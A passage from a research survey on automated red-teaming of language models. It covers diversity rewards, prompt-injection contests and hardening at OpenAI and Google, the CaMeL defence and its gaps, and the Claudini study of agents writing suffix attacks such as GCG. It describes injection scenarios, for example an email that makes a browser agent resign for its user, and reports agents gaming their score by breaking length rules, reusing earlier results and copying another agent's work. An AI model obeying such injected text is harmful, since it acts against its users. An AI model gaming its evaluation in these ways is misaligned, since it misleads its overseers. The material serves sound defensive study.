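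Even a full archive can lack variety. Removing the wording check in step 3 raised the success rate from 92% to 99% but made the prompts much more alike. Their *self-BLEU*, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many short word sequences the texts share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had put nearly the same prompt in many cells. This can happen because it files each prompt under the mutator's target cell without checking that the prompt has that cell's style.

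### Rewarding novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, did without a grid and changed the reward in reinforcement learning instead. In simplified form, their attacking model maximises

harm + λ₁ × (new wording) + λ₂ × (new meaning) + λ₃ × (randomness) − β × (departure from ordinary language)

where λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and β set the weight of each part. New wording means a low self-BLEU against all earlier prompts. For new meaning, the method compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An attack becomes less rewarding each time the model repeats it, which pushes the model to try something else. Randomness alone did much less for variety than comparing new prompts with earlier ones.

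In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI separated choosing an attack's goal from finding ways to achieve it. They had a language model write thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging whether a reply met it. The attacking model then made a series of attempts at each goal and received a higher reward for attempts that differed from its earlier ones.

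The researchers wanted to reward differences in style, not just topic. Two requests for a satirical newspaper column, each about a different crime, differ in topic but use the same trick. So they removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goals and compared what was left.

They also multiplied the parts of the reward instead of adding them. Suppose one attack scores 0.95 for success and 0.05 for novelty, and another scores 0.5 for both. Adding would give each attack a reward of 1.0, but multiplying gives the first about 0.05 and the second 0.25, so the attacking model cannot make up for a lack of novelty with more success.

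The table shows their results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo. Higher diversity scores mean that the attacks differ more.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goals, plus reward for any difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
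| Goals, plus reward for a new style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The new rewards made the attacks much more varied and only modestly less successful. However, results differed considerably between training runs, especially for the curiosity reward, and each row averages only three runs.

The success rates are also misleading, because they count any reply that OpenAI's general moderation filter flagged, whether or not it met the attack's goal. The two methods in the last rows met their goals only 3% of the time. The attacking model had mostly produced whatever set off the filter, regardless of the goal it was given. The method worked better on prompt injections, where the goal's own question was the only test of success. The version with the style reward succeeded 35% of the time on these, compared with 2% without training.

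### Collecting attacks and combining them

Another way to get variety is to start with many known methods. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records how well each attack method has worked, alone and in combination, and uses the record to choose what to try next. A separate agent searches for recent papers on jailbreaks, picks promising methods and writes code for them. It tests each method on a sample of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for comparing attacks, and reworks any that succeed less than 30% of the time.

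The system started with four methods devised by people and added eight, including some that the agent built by combining ideas from several papers. Against Llama 3.1 70B, it succeeded on 82% of requests with all twelve methods, 75% with only the original four, and 78% with only the eight additions. The agent's methods were thus about as good as the human ones, but combining the two sets raised the success rate by only a few points.

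In the same test, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 18% of requests. It never succeeded against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while AutoRedTeamer reached 28%. This is weak evidence against Rainbow Teaming, because a rival team ran the comparison and HarmBench counts only particular harmful answers, while Rainbow Teaming was designed to find any harmful answer that fits its categories. On GPT-4o, AutoRedTeamer reached 69%, while AutoDAN-Turbo, a system that develops its own strategies, reached 76%.

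Reading the literature helps a defender test against a new attack soon after its publication, but it helps with unpublished attacks only where the agent can build them from published ideas.

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One looked for better ways to combine known harmful requests and jailbreak tactics. They started from WildTeaming, an earlier method that picks a request and a tactic at random from a public collection and has a language model turn them into an attack. The collection's roughly 50,500 requests and 13,300 tactics form about 670 million pairs, so a run of 10,000 trials can test only about one pair in 67,000.

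Their system learns which pairs to try. In each trial it picks 500 pairs at random, and a small neural network estimates each pair's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is. The system then draws a random number for each pair from the range of plausible values and tries the pair with the highest number. Suppose the network estimates one pair's chance of success at 0.30, give or take 0.02, and another's at 0.25, give or take 0.15. Despite its lower estimate, the second pair will get the higher number more than a third of the time, so the system keeps testing pairs whose estimates are uncertain. Because the network takes embeddings as input, a success with one pair can raise its estimates for similar pairs that the system has never tried.

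One setting controls how strongly the system favours what has already worked. The table compares random combination with two versions of the system, a "subtle" one that explores more and an "aggressive" one that explores less. For each, it gives the number of successful attacks in 10,000 trials and, in brackets, the number of different harmful requests among them.

| Target | Random | Subtle | Aggressive |
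|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama 3 70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

Against Llama 3 70B, the aggressive version had five times as many successes as random combination but covered only 22% more requests. The subtle version had about a third as many successes as the aggressive one but covered more requests than either of the other two methods. The aggressive version still used a wide range of tactics, so it had narrowed its requests more than its tactics.

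The network also worked against models it had not been trained on. After training on Mistral 7B, the aggressive version succeeded 25% of the time against Llama 3 70B, compared with 9% for random combination. But the successful attacks fell into categories already present in the public collection, according to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, so the system is a new method for finding instances of known kinds of attack.

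### What counts as a different attack

AFL gets its table of edges from the program under test, but people choose the axes of a Rainbow Teaming archive. The search can cover only the combinations they thought of, so it could fill all 100 cells and still miss a new class of attack. For example, a 2022 archive with axes for risk and style would have had no cell for prompt injection through a web page, because every cell assumes that the attacker is the user. Someone could have added an axis for where the text comes from, but only after realising that it mattered.

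Text-based measures of diversity avoid fixed categories but are easy to inflate. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacking model could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks. They also noticed that attacks generated using the curiosity reward scored fairly well for diversity but looked much alike to a human reader. Text-based measures can also underestimate diversity, since two prompts that differ by one word may exploit different weaknesses.

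For a defender, a more useful test of whether two attacks differ is whether the same repair stops both. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 prompts from their archives, then tried 300 others that the same method had found. The success rate of those 300 fell from 92% to 0.3%, which suggests that the repair covered nearly everything in the archives. But when they ran Rainbow Teaming again on the repaired model, the new attacks succeeded 39% of the time, so a new search was a much harder test than the 300 prompts.

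### Judges that make mistakes

All these searches rely on automatic judges. Samvelyan and colleagues checked theirs on 100 replies and found that the judges agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. Two people agreed on 83% of the replies, GPT-4 agreed with people on 81%, and Llama Guard, a model trained to spot unsafe text, agreed with people on 78%.

Judges agreed less in other comparisons. In a test of cyberattack prompts, an automatic judge counted every attack in the archive as a success, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%, depending on the target. Samvelyan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 prompts to elicit 100 specific harmful behaviours. Llama Guard counted 66 of the prompts as successful, but a classifier made for that list of behaviours counted eight.

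Hong and colleagues reported 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 7B, a model whose developers had measured no toxic replies on an earlier test. In one of the four examples they printed, the model politely explains that the questioner cannot become a doctor because it is a language model, a reply the judge rated 94% likely to be toxic. Another reply, which denies that a Chinese cook has a personal life, could reasonably offend someone. The other two are equally polite and merely absurd. Four examples are too few to show how many of the 196 were false alarms, but the search had evidently learned to produce at least some replies that the judge wrongly rated as toxic.

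A search favours replies that fool the judge, so the judge's error rate may be higher on the replies the search selects than on ordinary replies.

Even if its error rate stays fixed, a judge can greatly overestimate the success rate when real successes are rare. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026), which evolves whole attack systems instead of single prompts, compared its judge with the majority vote of human reviewers. The judge recognised 93% of the harmful replies but also flagged 25% of the harmless ones. Suppose a well-defended model gives ten harmful replies in 1,000. A judge with those error rates would flag about nine of the ten, along with nearly 250 harmless replies, so the measured success rate would be about 26% instead of 1%. The 25% is a rough figure, because the published percentages are consistent with a sample of 200 replies with only 52 harmless ones. It may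 also be lower for plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. On HarmBench, Zymet and colleagues reported success on 100% of requests against Mistral 7B and 93% against Llama 3 70B, but they allowed up to 150 attempts per request and counted one success as enough. If a judge wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, it would credit an attack that never works with success on

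1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

of requests. The real error rate could be much lower, and the attacks clearly worked often in the earlier trials, but the example shows why a score of this kind needs human checks.

Perez and colleagues suggested using an unreliable judge only to pick out candidates, which people or other classifiers then check. This second check can catch false alarms but not harmful replies that the judge missed, because it covers only the replies that the judge flagged. Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch more harmful replies but also produce more false alarms to check.

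## Prompt injection: public contests and trained attackers

The searches described so far mostly look for better or more varied attacks of known kinds. Prompt injection through data was a new class of attack, and no automated search found it. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) worked it out from how developers were connecting language models to search engines and email, then demonstrated it.

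### Reasoning from a design

Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues saw that this assumption fails once a model reads web pages or emails. Their argument has three steps:

1. A language model follows instructions in ordinary language, so a text can act on it much as a program acts on a computer.
2. Retrieved text and the user's request share one channel, so the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions.
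3. Anyone who can publish a web page or send an email can therefore give the model instructions. Letting it read untrusted text is like running a stranger's program.

Security experts already had lists of the harm a malicious program can do, and Greshake and colleagues adapted one to language models. Their list includes stealing data, committing fraud, falsifying summaries and making a service unusable. An email assistant could spread a worm by reading a malicious message and sending copies of it to other people.

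Researchers demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications that they built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page that a user had open in the Edge browser, and instructions hidden from the user on that page redirected it. The demonstrations proved that the attack was possible but didn't measure how often it would work.

### A contest with 464 participants

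*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest that tested how easily people can find such attacks. The company Gray Swan ran the contest with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security, and offered $40,000 in prizes. An earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), included both prompt injections and attacks by the user.

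The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use tools such as email, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant controls the text of one marketing email, and has to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Contestants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause. They could try texts on 13 models, which were given false names, before submitting a text for judging.

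Contestants made 271,588 distinct attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded with 8,648, or 3.2% of all attempts. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and against Claude Opus in 13.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded against Kimi only 4.8% of the time. Across all models, the correlation between scores on that test and the attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Dziemian and colleagues think that how a developer trains a model matters more than its general ability.

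### What a rate of 0.5% means

At a success rate of 0.5%, contestants needed about 200 attempts for each success. The rate measures how hard it was for a crowd of mixed skill to find a working text, not how often that text works afterwards. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A criminal could search for a working text in private and send victims only that text.

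Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound because real attackers usually can't see the conversation or the agent's tools. Attackers without that access will probably fail more often. But a skilled attacker could still exceed the average rate, because it includes beginners' attempts and early drafts.

The rates also leave out harmful actions that the agent revealed to the user, even though telling the user is little help if the agent has already sent the money. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives its rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's reply met the other criteria in 24% of such cases, so, given its overall rate, it must have carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts.

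The models were from 2025, and most ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The organisers also asked companies to turn off their filters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest up to August 2026, followed by a three-week competition against deployed agent software. That competition should better represent the products people use.

### Attacks that work on other models

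To see how far attacks carry over, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful ones on all 13 models and two others. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL fell for 53% of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 for 2.5%. The results depended heavily on where an attack came from:

- The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.
- Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but between 25% and 64% worked on weaker models.

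Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that some attacks are stronger than others and only the strongest work on the most robust models. Contestants could also adapt a text that worked on one model for another, which would make attacks seem to carry over more often. Either way, a developer learns more from a few attacks that work on a robust model than from many that work on a weak one.

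The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and one person contributed all 63 versions of an attack that presents the agent's situation as a simulation. With minor changes, the attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who hired a few testers could easily miss such a person, which is a good argument for opening the search to the public.

### OpenAI's trained attacker

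Contests take time to organise, but developers keep changing their models. In OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company describes a language model that searches for attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser. The search works as follows:

1. The attacking model proposes an injection, such as an email containing hidden instructions.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
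3. The attacking model uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacks that succeed, so the model becomes better at producing them.

The record shows the attacking model where an attempt went wrong, which a yes-or-no answer would not. It also gives OpenAI an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see the agent's full reasoning.

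In one attack the model found, a malicious email tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows its instructions and resigns on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI, the attacking model can make an agent carry out harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps.

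When the search finds new attacks, OpenAI trains the browser agent to ignore them and then runs the search against the updated agent. It also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the agent. OpenAI can add attacks it observes in the outside world to the same cycle. By December 2025, it had given all Atlas users an agent trained this way.

OpenAI says this update followed the discovery of a "new class" of prompt injections. Its example is better described as a new instance of a known class, because defenders already knew that a stranger's email could contain instructions.

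OpenAI does not report success rates from before or after the training, the number of attacks found or the cost, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the browser became. It says the model found strategies that its human testers had missed, but not how many of the testers' attacks the model missed. It also does not say whether it rewarded the model for varied attacks. Without such a reward, reinforcement learning can settle on a single trick. The company does not expect anyone to solve prompt injection completely.

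### One round of the cycle at Google

Google DeepMind published figures for a similar cycle in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The team tested agents whose conversation with the user contained a secret, such as a passport number. The user asked for a summary of an email or calendar event that an attacker had written. The attack succeeded if the agent called a function that passed the secret to the attacker.

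The attacker doesn't know the secret or the earlier conversation, so one text has to work in many conversations. Shi and colleagues used three methods to search for such texts, and tested the results on 500 conversations that the search had not used:

- *Actor-Critic* uses one model to write attacks and another to suggest improvements, based on how likely the target was to make the harmful call.
- *Beam Search* starts with a plain request for the secret, adds random tokens, and keeps those that make the call more likely.
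- *TAP* (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) has a model write variations on an attack and continues from the most promising ones. It sees only the target's replies.

The agent either passes on the secret or doesn't, so TAP needed another way to compare failed attacks. Shi and colleagues used *edit distance*, the number of characters that must change to turn the agent's reply into the harmful call. The distance is perhaps a dozen characters if the agent makes the harmful call but writes a placeholder where the passport number should be, and may be hundreds if it writes an ordinary summary.

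Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one method succeeded in more than 70% of conversations in every setting. Creating a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

Shi and colleagues then trained Gemini 2.5 on such attacks. A fourth program rewrote successful attacks into many thousands of variations. To produce examples of good behaviour, the researchers gave the model the same attacks with a warning added, and kept the replies in which it ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning.

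They first tried attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5. In a set of 1,799 prompts, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They then ran the searches again, directly against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the best attack from each search obtained a passport number.

| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
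| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which is the average fall in percentage points across the six comparisons. But an attacker would choose the best method, and the highest success rate of any method fell from 99.8% to 53.6% with email and only from 100% to 94.6% with the calendar. TAP needed 2,160 queries in both cases, fewer than the 2,700 and 4,320 it needed against Gemini 2.0.

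The training examples included attacks through the email function but not the calendar function. This may help explain why TAP still worked so well through the calendar, but it cannot be the only reason, because the training weakened the other two methods more there than through email. The training stopped almost all attacks made of random tokens, but attacks in ordinary language remained effective.

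As with KataGo, a repair that stopped most old attacks was much less effective against a new search. The cycle of attack and repair is still worthwhile because it removes attacks that someone could reuse with little effort.

A second layer of defence helped more in this case. When Shi and colleagues added a warning after the untrusted text telling Gemini 2.5 not to reveal private information, TAP's success in the calendar test fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the same warning could stop Gemini from sending a passport number to a travel agent when the user wants it to.

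### CaMeL: taking the decision away from untrusted text

Training makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions. CaMeL, a plan-then-execute defence that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tries to prevent those instructions from determining the agent's actions at all. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how CaMeL builds on his earlier proposal to use two models. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and plans the actions but never sees untrusted text, while a *quarantined* model reads that text but cannot use tools.

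Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder there.

An instruction in the email cannot add a step to this program, but it could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the reminder would go to the attacker. Willison's original design had this flaw. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may see it, and checks these labels against a policy before each action. If the address came from an untrusted email, the policy can block the message or require the user's approval.

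*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first part of the guarantee *control-flow integrity*. The agent's actions must follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but cannot add a branch. The second part is that the system enforces the security policy on every tool call. Neither part depends on a model recognising an attack, so an attacker cannot break the guarantee through better wording alone.

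### The cost in completed tasks

Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, though estimates vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues also used. This is weak evidence, because the figure is second-hand, they cite a different paper for it, and they give no rate for an agent without CaMeL.

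*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that none of 629 test attacks got past an adapted version of CaMeL. With that version, the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 with SecureClaw, though a rival's adaptation may not show CaMeL at its best. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the drop in completed tasks tended to be smaller with more capable models, so results from older models may overstate it.

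Some tasks, such as reading a file and following its instructions, conflict with CaMeL's design, as they do with other plan-then-execute defences. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes two trials in which the privileged model got around this conflict by writing a program that could run any tool the file's instructions called for. With policy checks switched off, the attacker's instructions then worked. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

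### Attacks that CaMeL leaves open

An attacker may not need to give any instructions. False data can be enough, for instance if an email imitates the layout of the surrounding records so that the quarantined model extracts the wrong value. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested such attacks on several versions of CaMeL:

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
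| No defence | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with strict policies | 0% |

The strict version also tracks indirect influence. Suppose a plan pays a bill today if an email contains the word "urgent" and on Friday otherwise. The email determines the payment date, even though the date isn't copied from it. Strict tracking catches this, but somebody has to write policies that cover every such case without blocking ordinary work, which is much harder in a real company than in a test.

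The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent reads a database, a second coordinates the work and a third sends messages, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. They hid an instruction in the database, then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as its user's and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

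This experiment used no security policies, so the failure was in control-flow integrity, not in a rule about who may receive private data. Such failures were rare in a larger test, where attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own copy of CaMeL. The rate fell to zero when Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents pass instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

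CaMeL's guarantee leaves other gaps. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL trusts whatever the user types. Greshake and colleagues had already described how attackers can exploit such trust by tricking users into pasting malicious text into a chatbot. CaMeL also doesn't ensure that a summary is true or harmless to the person who reads it. And a program can leak a secret number without sending it anywhere. If the program fetches a web page once for each unit of the number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

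Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that the policies also depend on users, who have to write and maintain them and who may start approving everything if they must approve too many actions. An attacker who gets a false address into the plan then only needs a user to approve one action without checking it.

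## Agents that write attack algorithms: Claudini

People designed almost all the search algorithms described so far, even where a language model wrote the attacks. AutoRedTeamer, whose agent coded new attack methods from published papers, was a partial exception. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave agents the whole job of writing a search algorithm, measuring how well it worked and writing a better one. These agents look for better ways to search, unlike Mythos Preview, which looks for flaws in a program.

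### Which of 10⁹⁰ suffixes to test

An attacker can often change what a language model writes by adding a *suffix*, a short run of extra tokens, to its input. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has

32,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰

possible values. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the gradient search mentioned at the start of this report, comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It often finds a suffix that works after testing about a quarter of a million.

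The attacker first chooses a *target*, the tokens that the model should output. In a jailbreak this is usually the opening of a reply that agrees to the request, because a model that has started to agree tends to continue. GCG then scores each suffix by its *token-forcing loss*:

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | c, x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the suffix, c is the rest of the input, and tᵢ is the i-th token of the target. The model assigns probability p to tᵢ given the input and the earlier target tokens. The sum runs over all target tokens, and log is the natural logarithm.

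Suppose the target has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0. If a new suffix raises the second probability to 0.2, the loss falls to about 2.3. The model will probably still not output the target, but the lower loss means that the new suffix is closer to producing it.

GCG uses the gradient of this loss to decide what to change. It starts with an arbitrary suffix and repeats four steps:

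1. It computes the gradient for every position in the suffix and every token in the vocabulary. This gives 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 estimates of how much a single swap would change the loss.
2. At each position it keeps the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. It picks 512 of these at random and runs the model on each to measure the real loss.
4. It makes the swap with the lowest loss.

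The third step is needed because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a whole token is a large one. Gradient-based estimates are good enough to produce a shortlist but too rough to pick the best swap.

GCG differs only slightly from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. With the same number of tests per step, GCG made a small open model, Vicuna 7B, output an exact target text in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

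### An agent that rewrites the search

By 2026, researchers had published dozens of descendants and rivals of GCG. Panfilov and colleagues gave an agent working code for 33 methods, along with their results, and asked for something better. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. In each round, it

1. read the existing algorithms and their results,
2. wrote a new algorithm,
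3. ran it on a fixed budget of computation, and
4. used the resulting loss to decide what to try next.

Each new algorithm joined the collection, so later ones could build on it.

In the main task, the algorithm had to find a 15-token suffix that would make a model output ten tokens picked at random from its vocabulary. Because this target was deliberately meaningless, a phrase that makes models more agreeable would not help, and a low loss should reflect better searching. Each algorithm was limited to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per target, so it could not win simply by running longer. By the paper's formula, that is enough to test nearly 300,000 suffixes on a model with seven billion parameters.

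Across 100 experiments, the agent worked on three small open models in turn: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. For comparison, Panfilov and colleagues used Optuna, a program that tunes an algorithm's settings, to run 100 trials on each of 25 published methods. By its sixth experiment, the agent had beaten the best of those 2,500 trials.

Claudini also reports runs with other agents on the task. The table shows losses on Qwen for the five targets used in development and for targets the agents had never seen.

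| Algorithm | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest published method, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| Same method, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best by GLM 5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Best by GPT-5.5 (without a shortcut described below) | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Best by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Best by Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

These losses appear to be averages per token. If so, a loss of 2.45 means the model gave each target token a probability of about 9% on average, and a loss of 0.26 means about 77%. Another published method did slightly better than the tuned one in the table, but its held-out loss of 2.24 is still far above 0.26.

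The advantage was much less consistent on other models. The next table compares the same Opus algorithm with the best published method for each model, tuned or not. The paper reports two slightly different figures for Qwen, so the one in this table doesn't match the one above.

| Model | Used in development | Opus algorithm | Best published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 0.27 | 2.24 |
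| Llama 2 7B | yes | 4.49 | 3.05 |
| Gemma 7B | yes | 2.33 | 2.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | no | 1.41 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | no | 0.77 | 2.01 |

The Opus algorithm averages 1.85 across the five models, and the best single published method averages 2.51. But an attacker who could pick the best published method for each model would average 2.00, almost as good as the Opus algorithm. Picking the best Opus algorithm for each model gives 1.53. The agent improved on earlier work, but by less than the result on Qwen suggests.

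### From random tokens to prompt injection

Panfilov and colleagues then tried the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, the hardened model that appeared as MetaSecAlign in the retest of twelve defences. They hid an instruction and a suffix in the data that accompanied 50 ordinary requests, and counted an attack as successful if the model printed a certain word instead of doing what the user had asked. The best algorithms by Opus and Kimi succeeded every time, compared with 92% for the best one by GPT-5.5 and 82% for the best tuned baseline.

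No agent had worked on Meta-SecAlign or on prompt injection, so the algorithms had not simply adapted to the models used in development. However, each algorithm searched for new suffixes using Meta-SecAlign's own gradients rather than reusing earlier ones.

The attacks also operated directly on token IDs. Some of the winning sequences would become different tokens if written out as text and tokenized again, so an attacker who can only send an email might be unable to use them. Nasr and colleagues had already shown that the model was weak by attacking it successfully, without gradients, on a harder task.

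In a separate experiment on a safety classifier, the agent's algorithms again did better than the published ones on requests held back from development.

### Recombination and invention

Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithm among the results. The best Opus algorithm combines two published techniques, ADC and LSGM. ADC keeps a blend of many tokens at each position, adjusts the blend gradually using the gradient, and narrows it to a single token. LSGM weakens part of the gradient signal as it passes back through the network. The agent combined the two in its sixth version, made one setting independent of another in a later version, and then tried 46 variations that changed only settings. At least 87 of the 124 versions from this run changed only settings.

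Kimi arrived at the same combination of ADC and LSGM in a separate run. Panfilov and colleagues suspect it may be a local optimum, a design that small changes cannot improve even though a very different one might be better. Both agents started from the same 33 methods, which makes the overlap less surprising.

The ideas closest to invention were ways to get a stalled search moving again, such as replacing a few tokens at random when the loss stops falling, but this technique is already old in other kinds of optimisation. In the random-target run, the versions that used it reached training losses of 0.37 and 0.90, worse than the 0.12 reached through recombination and tuning.

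Panfilov and colleagues tested how much the agents relied on the library by repeating the Qwen run with only GCG in it. The best training loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12 for Opus and from 1.06 to 6.03 for GPT-5.5. The agents still had internet access, and Opus used it to find another published method, so it did not reach 2.12 from scratch. That loss is better than the strongest published method's at its default settings, but not after that method is tuned.

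This is good evidence that the agents depended on human ideas, but human researchers depend on earlier ideas too. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that all the elements of GCG already existed in similar forms, and attributed its success to combining them carefully. Some of the progress since then may be smaller than it looks. After tuning with Optuna, the original GCG averaged 3.26 across the five models, about the same as its best successor at default settings (3.23). A defender who tests only against published attacks at their default settings will underestimate an attacker who tunes them.

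Panfilov and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what such agents can do. Their agents had to test every idea as a complete attack, whereas a person would look at intermediate results and follow up on anything odd. A more flexible set-up might well produce newer ideas, but the researchers did not try one. The agents found new methods but not a new class of attack, because the attacker still has the same goal and access as in GCG.

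### How the agents gamed the score

In one run on the safety classifier, the Opus agent ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions and began to exploit how the experiment measured progress. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random starting points. It also started each run from the best suffix of the previous run, so a suffix that had taken dozens of compute budgets to find was scored as if it had taken one. About half of the run's 189 versions were attempts of this kind. They reduced the training loss from about 1.2 to 0.03, but only by fitting the suffix to the single request used in development, and the gain disappeared on held-out requests.

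GPT-5.5 found a different shortcut within eight attempts. The suffix could have 15 tokens and the target had only 10, so the agent's algorithm copied the target into the suffix before starting to search. This works because language models tend to repeat their input, as Nasr and colleagues had also found.

Held-out targets could not expose this trick because it works with any target. Its loss on them was 0.04, the lowest of any algorithm. Its weakness showed only on Meta-SecAlign, where it did worse than the tuned baseline. Panfilov and colleagues had already told the agent to stop using it and left it out of the main comparison. New examples of the same task would not have been enough to reveal the weakness, so they also needed to test on a different task.

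Copying can also make an agent look more inventive than it is. In the run without the library, the GPT-5.5 agent found that a Claude agent was using the same processors, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

### Attacking defences in unfamiliar code

The agents in *Claudini* started with running models, working gradients and a clear score. Someone attacking an unfamiliar defence may have to set all of this up first. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could do that for published defences of image classifiers.

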